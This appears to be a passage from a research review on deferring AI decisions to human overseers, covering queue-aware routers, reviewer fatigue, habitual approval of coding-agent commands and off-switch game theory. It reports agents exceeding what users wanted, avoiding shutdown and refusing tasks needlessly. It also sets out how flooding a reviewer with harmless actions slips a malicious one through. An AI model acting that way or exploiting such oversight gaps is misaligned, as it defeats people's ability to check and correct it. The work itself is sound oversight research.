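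A fixed threshold can instead leave reviewers with nothing to do while the AI makes avoidable mistakes, as happens when all of one day's posts fall just short of it. In the worst case, the average loss from these simple policies exceeds that of a benchmark with the same review capacity by an amount proportional to ℓ. For the queue-aware rule, the excess grows only like √ℓ. If people view posts for 100 times as long, the excess can grow 100-fold under the simple policies and about tenfold under the queue-aware rule.

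### Learning only from reviewed cases

These rules require knowing how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. A router that has to learn this during deployment gets feedback only on the cases it defers, and the feedback is delayed because each deferred case waits in the queue.

When the router learns the model's accuracy only from the cases it defers, an estimate that is too high can persist. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at some confidence level, and the router should defer whenever accuracy is below 80%. If the router begins with four reviews, there is a 13% chance that the model is right on all of them. The router then estimates accuracy at 100% and stops deferring at that level. It gets no more reviews there, so the estimate stays at 100% while the model gives wrong answers 40% of the time. The router does correct an estimate that is too low, because it keeps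 deferring and receiving answers.

Saketos and colleagues therefore use a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy that the reviews so far leave plausible. If a share s of n reviews found the model right, the estimate is the smallest q for which

n × kl(s, q) ≤ log T + log log T.

T is the total number of rounds, and kl(s, q) measures how badly a true accuracy of q would fit the observed share s. With 100,000 rounds, four right answers out of four give an estimate of only 3%. Even if the model is right every time, the estimate takes 63 reviews to rise above 80%. Meanwhile, the router keeps deferring at that level whenever the queue is short enough.

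This caution leads to extra reviews. The team also tested a router that used plain averages, running it 100 times on one set of mathematics problems. Its excess loss, counting one wrong answer as 1, ranged from 11 to 10,658 depending on its early luck. The pessimistic router averaged about 300, which was worse than the luckiest runs but far better than the unluckiest.

The team also proved limits on regret, their term for the total extra cost compared with a router that knew the model's accuracy at every confidence level from the beginning. With K levels, and every accuracy at least γ away from the thresholds that matter, regret over T rounds grows at most like K log T / γ. In the worst case, it grows at most like √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million increases log T by half and √T tenfold, so regret per round shrinks in both cases. The team also proved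 that no method can do much better in general.

A cautious estimate is not always enough, because deferring a case accomplishes nothing until a reviewer opens it. Lykouris and Weng give an example with text posts, which are harmful half of the time, and videos, which are harmful 95% of the time. Each type has its own queue, and reviewers always take the next post from the longer one. The text queue is always longer, so almost certainly nobody ever reviews a video. Without any data on videos, the AI leaves them all up. Lykouris and Weng's remedy is to add a separate queue that holds a single post whose review would help the AI learn. Reviewers take that post first. Random audits would also supply the missing data, but both methods leave less time for other reviews.

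Both teams assume that reviewers are always right. In the earlier example, deferring a case on which the model had a 0.8 chance of being right saved an expected loss of 2. If the reviewer is right only 90% of the time, it saves 1, which is just enough to cover the marginal cost when the queue is empty. Reviewers' mistakes can also make the model look less accurate than it is, so the router defers too often. If reviewers also become less accurate as their workload rises, a long queue does more harm than these formulas imply.

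### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence that sorting cases by risk can save reviewers' time comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

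Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the final workload and detection figures in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen.

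| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group, yet found more cancers, with about the same rate of false alarms. If fewer readings had led to more missed cancers, these would have appeared later as interval cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower than with double reading, with a margin of uncertainty from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial's standard allowed a rate up to 20% higher.

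This rules out a large increase but does not establish a decrease, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as a reduction due to AI. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found only after the two years, and some might never have caused harm. As *Augmentation or erosion* points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

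The sorting reduced the number of readings, but the additional cancers detected may be due more to the marks on the images, and the trial can't separate the two effects. It also used one AI system in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Screening is an easier setting than a blackout because clinics schedule the appointments and a mammogram can wait for a reader.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, so the software never closed a case by itself. Radiologists averaged about 1.15 readings per woman in the AI group and 2.07 in the other group. Because every woman's mammogram needed at least one reading, sorting could have saved at most about 52% of readings, and the trial came close to that limit. Saving much more would mean leaving some mammograms unread by any person, which the trial did not test.

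## Fatigue and habitual approval

The formulas for queues and workload limits assume that a reviewer is as careful on the hundredth case of the day as on the first. If people review less carefully as cases mount up, each deferral adds waiting time and makes later reviews worse. Attention may fade over a long session, and people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests may also approve the next one without reading it.

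### Attention over a long session

In the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after the first 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. The psychologist Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and some workplaces have rules to limit it. Airport baggage screeners, for example, take a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

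Most of the evidence that people miss more targets as a session goes on comes from laboratories, where a miss harms nobody. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied real work, following 360 experts who read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme. The share of cancers they found did not fall over the course of 200 women's mammograms read without a break of 20 minutes or more, which takes most readers over two hours. The readers sped up, from 74 seconds per woman to 55, and raised fewer false alarms. They recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman.

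These experts chose their own pace and could stop when they felt tired. A person who has to answer an AI agent's requests as they arrive may not be able to do either. An earlier Norwegian study of 148 radiologists did find a small decline. They detected 5% fewer cancers after 100 cases than in the first ten, but also raised 19% fewer false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became more reluctant to recall women during a session, and that this affected cancer detection more in Norway. A designer therefore can't assume that accuracy falls with the number of cases.

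### When problems are rare

The evidence on rarity is more consistent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which people missed targets four times as often when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They describe miss rates rising from 10% to 30% or 40% when targets become rare. People could still tell targets from other items about as well, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. The smaller studies found the largest effects, so the published average may be too high.

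Feedback after every answer made this shift larger. When almost nothing is a target, the feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find.

Boredom may also be part of the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them at intervals whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare.

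In a deferral system, the router determines how rare problems are in the overseer's queue. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions, 10 of them dangerous. If the overseer reviews all 200, 5% of the cases are dangerous. If the router sends only the riskiest 60, and these include 9 of the dangerous ones, the share is 15%. A more selective router may therefore make overseers more accurate on each case, even if they never get tired.

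A designer can also add known problems to the queue. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered 50 extra trials, each with a target and feedback, among 250 ordinary ones. People then found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that appeared more often in the extra trials. Airports already train and monitor screeners with software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Fake dangerous commands might likewise keep a reviewer of AI agents alert, but they would use up reviews and might not help with kinds of danger that nobody thought to plant.

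### Approving by habit

Doctors who receive constant computer warnings often override them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible reasons. Doctors may have too much work, or they may have seen the same alert so often that they no longer notice it. Fewer cases would help an overloaded reviewer, but a reviewer who has stopped noticing alerts may need alerts that look different or contain more information.

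AI agents that write software provide a lot of evidence on fatigue and habitual approval, because people have to approve both the code and many of the steps the agents take to produce it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments fell by 22% between the first and last tenths.

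Reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general, because approval of human-written changes to the same projects fell over the same months. But the team did not measure code quality, and the AI tools received updates during the study, so better code might explain the increase in approvals and the drop in comments. However, a reviewer's experience predicted approval, while the calendar date hardly did. If better code were the whole reason, newcomers should have become more approving over time too.

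Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review an agent's requests carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often did so, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

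### Anthropic's test with planted commands

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before it runs commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer might approve even more, and the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

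Anthropic therefore tested people with commands that they should have rejected. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated check, in which an AI model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

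| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check for every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers added little because they rejected only 5% of the commands that the check allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

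Testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. This fits habitual approval, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through more than 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. If the catch rate had stayed at 17%, testers would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed more than 870.

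The study's main weakness is that the testers worked in an environment set up for the test, where they had no files of their own to lose. Developers working on their own projects know which files matter and suffer if those files disappear, so they would probably catch more than 13.6%, though the study can't show how much more.

Anthropic also studied real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These users had real projects at stake, but they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work or their caution.

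The check's 89% also depends on the commands being clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because the check did not cover some file edits. Anthropic, which sells the product, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

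The testers saw a stream of mostly routine requests. Anthropic did not test whether people do better when they see only the few requests that the automated check flags as doubtful, which would be the most useful comparison for deferral.

### Returning control after repeated blocks

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. As Anthropic describes it, edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. Everything else goes through a fast filter. If the filter flags an action, the model checks it again and reasons about it before deciding. In a sample of ordinary use, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of actions. The second check reduced this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

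The check uses the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. If nobody is there to ask, the program stops.

The limits make sense because false alarms are rare. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, three given actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times, and twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions. Repeated blocks therefore suggest either that the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't or that the check is wrong about this particular task. The user is well placed to tell which, because they know what the task was.

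Until then, the user gets few requests, so approval has less opportunity to become a habit. But returning to manual approval brings back the frequent requests that people tend to approve with little scrutiny. Anthropic does not report how well people review commands after such a return. Bondi and colleagues found that people judged images better when told that the model had deferred. This gives some reason to hope that people would review commands well too, although the study used photographs of animals.

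### Why people may read plans more closely

Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans Claude presents. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while even a short command may be hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. A user has to open the file to judge that request properly.

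Plans also come up less often than commands, and they let the user correct a misunderstanding or change the direction of the work before the agent has done much of it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

A user may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people detect danger. Anthropic planted dangerous commands but not dangerous plans, so its data can't show whether users would notice one harmful step in a long plan.

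Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. A system therefore shouldn't take frequent approval as a sign that the user wants fewer questions. The survey also offers some support for giving people more to look at. Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact changes to the code, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review. Diffs could be the reason, but the link may only mean that careful people read them.

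### A router that allows for fatigue

If accuracy does fall with workload, a router can allow for it. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present FALCON, a router that keeps count of how many cases the overseer has handled in the current session. They trained it with a simulated overseer who first warms up and then tires. Let n be the number of cases handled so far. Until the overseer reaches peak accuracy, at n₁ cases, accuracy is

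start + (peak − start) × (n/n₁)².

After that it is

floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − n₂))),

where n₂ is the midpoint of the decline and k sets how steep it is. With one of the team's example settings and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 80% and peaks at 95% after five cases. It is still above 94% after 50 cases, but falls to 72.5% after 100 and to just over 50% after 150.

FALCON bases each decision on the case and on n, the number of cases deferred so far. Each deferral therefore affects later ones, and comparing the overseer with the model one case at a time no longer gives the best result. Suppose the overseer has a 95% chance of being right on the current case and the model has an 85% chance, so that deferring gains 0.10 expected right answers. If the added fatigue lowers the overseer's accuracy by 0.005 on each of 40 later deferrals, the total loss is 0.20 expected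 right answers. This is more than the gain, so the router should let the model answer.

The team trained the router by reinforcement learning over many simulated sessions, giving it one point for each right answer, whoever gave the answer. The designer sets lower and upper limits on the deferral rate, such as 55% and 65%. If the rate falls outside these limits, training subtracts a penalty, whose weight grows until the rate is back within them. The team drew a new fatigue curve for each session so that the router would learn to work with many kinds of people without being fitted to each one.

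On four sets of images, FALCON's accuracy, averaged over all deferral rates, was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. The team also varied the speed of fatigue on a set of photographs in 100 categories, training every method on the pattern that it would face:

| Simulated overseer | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 78.8% | 79.6% |
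| Tires at a normal rate | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Tires rapidly | 67.4% | 72.4% |

FALCON's lead grew from 0.8 to 5.0 points as fatigue became more severe. When the simulated overseer stayed accurate, sharing the work brought no gain over using only the AI or only the human. Much of the benefit in the other conditions probably came from giving the overseer less work.

No real person took part in these tests. The simulated overseer's chance of error depended only on n, so no image was harder than any other and every case was equally tiring. A further test used a decline measured in 1997 among people reading mammograms, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best, but the overseer's answers were still simulated, and only the fatigue curve came from real readers. If overseers stay as accurate as the English mammogram readers did, a router trained to expect fatigue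 could leave the model with cases that the overseers would have judged better.

### When extra review lowers safety

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a model of approval requests to show how checking more actions could let more dangerous ones through. It assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches the reviewer's capacity. Reliability then falls by 0.02 with each further review until it levels off at 0.2.

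Suppose a router has 200 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a reviewer has a capacity of 50. The dangerous actions are spread evenly through whatever the reviewer sees. If the router sends all 200, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 50. Over the next 40, the chance of missing a dangerous action rises from 2% to 80%, and it stays there for the last 110. The average chance of a miss over all 200 is about 52%, so about 5.2 of the 10 dangerous actions get through.

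If the router sends only the riskiest 60, and these include 9 of the dangerous actions, the reviewer is past capacity for just the last ten and misses fewer than 0.2 on average. The dangerous action that the router never sent also gets through, which makes about 1.2 in total. Sending too few is also unsafe, as the first row of the table shows:

| Actions sent | Dangerous actions among them | Missed by the reviewer | Never sent | Total that get through |
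|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 60 | 9 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 10 | 5.2 | 0 | 5.2 |

The harm comes from routine requests that arrive before dangerous ones. If the reviewer could review all 200 requests, starting with the riskiest 60, only about 0.9 dangerous actions would get through, which is better than leaving the other 140 unreviewed. But an agent proposes actions one after another, and a reviewer usually can't wait for the full list.

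Turan ran the model on 125 actions, with risk scores from a language model. With a reviewer capacity of 50, the safest setting sent 72% of the actions for review and let through 22% of the dangerous ones. Sending every action for review let through 39% of the dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a router that sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When the router sent only 26% of routine actions for review, the attacker needed about 100 harmless ones before the reviewer began to miss anything.

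These results follow from the model's assumptions and, as Turan states, do not measure people. The harm from extra review comes from the assumed fall in reliability. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is worse than the model's most exhausted reviewer. If a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that, sending all 200 actions lets through about 9.2 of the 10 dangerous ones, and sending the riskiest 60 lets through about 8.7. Sending fewer actions still helps, but such a reviewer misses most of the dangerous ones either way.

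## Agents that ask before they act

A careless approval does the most harm when nobody can reverse the action. An agent's actions build on each other, whereas a wrong reading of one mammogram doesn't affect the next. An agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right and can't repair its mistakes will finish a 50-step task without an error only 61% of the time.

An agent does much better when it can repair its mistakes, so whether it should ask first depends on how much work an error would take to undo. Suppose a command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting a folder that took 200 hours to build. The expected loss is 12 minutes, so a question that takes two minutes of the user's time is worthwhile, provided the user would notice the danger. If a backup could restore the folder in an hour, the expected loss is less than four seconds, and the agent should run the command without asking.

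The agent also chooses when to ask. If a user tells it to free some disk space, it should ask after it has listed the files it would delete and before it deletes any. If it asks before looking at the disk, the user has nothing to judge, and if it asks after deleting the files, the answer comes too late. Asking about every possibility at the start wastes questions on situations that never come up, while stopping halfway through a change can leave things worse than either finishing or never starting.

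### Learning only from a mentor

Most learning algorithms discover good actions partly by trying bad ones, which is unacceptable for a surgical robot. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, a paper they have since revised, studied an agent that can ask instead. At each step it sees a situation and either acts or queries a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened before. "Catastrophe" here means any harm that nobody can repair, including a car crash or a serious medical error. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs:

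μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps. The usual standard for a learning algorithm, that its average loss per step should shrink to zero, is therefore too weak. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps has an error rate of 0.1%, but if each mistake carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 23,000.

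Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They want the total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. They also want the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor to approach zero, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs a way to apply them to new situations. The paper assumes "local generalization", meaning that if the agent copies what the mentor would do in a similar situation, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's action in the current situation by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

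### Why an agent may have to keep asking

Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. For any agent whose share of queries approaches zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1. This means there are environments where the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

In the proof, situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in the next. The danger of the wrong action is greatest in the middle of a section, where it equals L divided by twice the number of sections, and falls to zero at the edges.

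Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent makes 1,000 queries in a million steps. It makes no queries in at least 9,000 of the sections and has to guess there, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

This is a worst case, and many real environments are more regular. But it rules out a general guarantee that an agent can learn to be safe by asking only a few questions, however good the person answering them.

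### When questions can become rare

The positive theorem also requires the mentor to follow some rule from a family that the agent knows in advance, and that family must be simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For rules of the form "operate if the reading is below a cut-off", the VC dimension is 1, because no such rule gives "no" for a low reading and "yes" for a higher one. In the example with 10,000 sections, the VC dimension is 10,000, and it grows without limit as T does.

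A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can pick each situation exactly, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. Cut-off rules on a continuous scale have infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can keep choosing readings closer to the cut-off.

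Under either condition, this algorithm brings both the total regret and the share of queries towards zero:

1. The agent replaces the family with a finite list of representative rules and gives them equal weights.
2. At each step, it picks a rule at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes the action that the rule recommends.
3. It finds the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took that same action. If even that one is too different, it asks the mentor, copies the answer and records it.
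4. If the situation is familiar enough, it follows the rule.
5. On a small random share of steps, it queries the mentor anyway and lowers the weight of the rules that disagreed.

The random queries limit how often the agent departs from the mentor, and the familiarity check limits the danger each time it does. The check depends on the proposed action. For example, a surgical robot that proposes to cut needs a similar past case in which the mentor cut, because a similar case in which the mentor did not cut is no evidence that cutting is safe.

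### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 model compares the agent with a mentor who faces the same situations, but in practice one wrong action can lead the agent into situations the mentor would never have reached. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to settings where actions determine what happens next, some actions can't be undone, and nobody resets the agent.

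The 2025 paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two actions. One leads to "Heaven", with a high reward forever, and the other to "Hell", with a low one. An agent without help can't tell which is which, and it can't undo its choice. Some earlier theories judged an agent only by how well it did from its current position. By that standard an agent in Hell is perfect, because nothing it does there changes its reward. The paper instead compares the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who started from the same place.

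The proof converts one problem into another three times. It starts with an ordinary algorithm that receives the right answer after every step, and changes it to receive the answer only on randomly chosen steps. Adding the familiarity check then gives an agent that avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. Finally, the proof shows that such an agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem, measured here by adding payoffs instead of multiplying them. If that regret approaches zero, so does the shortfall per step.

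The guarantee is weak when situations are complicated. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on the share of steps with a query shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when n = 1 and about four million times as many when n = 10. A real agent might need far fewer questions than the bound allows, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with records of past decisions could help a lot. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

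### Real mentors and unfamiliar situations

Both theorems compare the agent with its mentor, so they guarantee little if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues accept this and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost-always-safe mentor exists for it. The paid testers in Anthropic's study, who rejected only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, would not qualify. But they were approving or refusing a command the agent had already written, while the mentor in the theory chooses an action from scratch. "What should I do with these files?" takes longer to answer than "May I delete these files?", but it gives the user less opportunity to agree out of habit.

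The mentor in these papers also answers immediately and always follows the same policy. Waymo's cars had human help available, but during the San Francisco blackout they sent requests faster than staff could answer them. An agent that asks whenever things look unfamiliar will tend to produce this kind of surge, because a change in the world makes many situations unfamiliar at the same time. The theorems limit the total number of questions but not how many arrive in an hour.

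The familiarity check is probably the hardest part to build. The theory requires an exact measure of distance between situations, which the 2025 paper compares to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has such a detector. When Saeed and colleagues tested distance from the training data on small language models, it separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance.

Part of the difficulty is choosing what to measure. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm normally carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to place them far apart. For software agents, the command "python3 setup.py" can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. An agent that has seen the harmless case and compares only the text of commands will treat the destructive one as familiar, so the comparison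 has to include the contents of setup.py.

### When an agent gains by deferring

In this theory, the designer programs the agent to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, studies whether an agent whose goal is to serve a person would choose to ask. In the game, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, so the human can switch it off. The human knows the action's value to them, U, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value.

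Acting is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth 0. A perfectly rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. This is never less than the value of acting or switching off.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

| Choice | Expected value |
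|---|---|
| Act immediately | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Stop | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect human | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Defer to a human who is right with probability q | 0.6 × 10q − 0.4 × 10(1 − q) = 10q − 4 |

An agent that acts makes the right choice 60% of the time. When the stakes are equal on both sides, deferring to an imperfect human is therefore better than acting only if q, the probability that the human chooses correctly, is above 0.6. This is the ordinary deferral rule, under which an agent defers when the human is more likely to be right.

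When the possible harm is greater, stopping becomes better than acting, so deferring should be compared with stopping. If the bad outcome is −100, acting is worth −34, stopping is worth 0, and deferring is worth 46q − 40. Deferring is then better than stopping only if the human is right more than 87% of the time. If an action could do grave harm and the overseer is unreliable, the agent does better to drop the action than to ask for approval.

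People also tend to make one kind of error more often than the other. If a reviewer allows every good action but stops only 13.6% of the bad ones, deferring is worth 6 − 4 × 0.864, or 2.54, with the original stakes. That is slightly better than acting, but a penalty of 0.6 for the interruption would cancel the benefit.

### Objections to the off-switch argument

The argument relies on the agent's uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent learns. At a 95% chance that the action is good, acting is worth 9, and asking a human who is always right adds only 0.5. Asking a human who is right less than 95% of the time adds nothing. The agent should defer less in this case if its 95% estimate is accurate. But language models are often overconfident, and an overconfident agent bypasses the human in the cases where a check would help most. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes scenarios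 in which a designer's error about what the human might value removes the agent's reason to obey a shutdown command.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that designers should build agents that stay uncertain about their objectives and treat a human's decision to intervene as evidence about those objectives. This works only if the agent's starting assumptions include the truth as a possibility. An agent that starts out certain that a file doesn't matter to the user can't learn otherwise from the user's behaviour.

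Another objection is that people give bad orders. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that works out the person's underlying preferences can do better than one that follows every order. They still favoured robots that lean towards obedience, because a robot may have the wrong model of what the person cares about and so disobey for the wrong reasons.

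The original game also assumes that the human knows at least as much as the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that an agent with private information sometimes avoids shutdown, even when it shares the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational. Letting the two communicate a limited amount can make the agent defer less. This matters for agents that have read thousands of files the user has never opened. The agent can explain what it found before asking, but the user then depends on an explanation that may be mistaken or misleading.

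### Needless and missing requests

An agent can fail by asking unnecessarily or by going ahead when it should have asked. Tests of whether agents stop at the right time give some idea of both failures. In *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at carrying out the tasks it should, and Claude Opus 4.7 was better at declining the tasks it should not carry out. Half the tasks in the test call for a stop, but very few do in everyday work.

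Suppose an agent should decline only 20 of 1,000 tasks. At the rates in the test, Opus would fail on about 230 of the other 980 and wrongly go ahead with four of the 20. Gemini would fail on about 93 and wrongly go ahead with seven. Opus is the better choice only if a wrongful action is roughly 50 times as bad as a failed task, which is plausible for a deleted database but not for a badly formatted report. The comparison is rough because some of the failures were presumably botched attempts rather than needless refusals. Declining is also cruder than asking, since a good question could let the agent complete many of the tasks in both groups.

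In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues removed details from bug descriptions and let coding agents question a simulated user who had the full description. The agents did much better when they asked questions, but they had trouble telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones. The models were older than today's, but the result still shows that getting useful information from a conversation is a different ability from noticing that one is needed, and the agents clearly lacked only the second.

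Training can discourage questions. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for completing a task and 0 otherwise. When a detail is missing, it has a 60% chance of success if it guesses and a 95% chance if it asks and someone answers, so asking scores higher on average. But in an automated exercise with nobody to answer, a run that ends with a question scores 0, so the agent learns to guess. Kalai and colleagues found the same problem in tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

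Giving an agent someone to ask can create the opposite problem, where it asks too often. If questions carry no penalty, the agent will ask even when it would guess correctly 94% of the time. If each question subtracts 0.1 points, it should ask only when its chance of guessing correctly is below 85%. If a wrong result is harmful and scores −10 instead of 0, that threshold rises to about 94%. A designer who rewards only finished tasks in effect treats a wrong action and an unfinished task as equally harmful.

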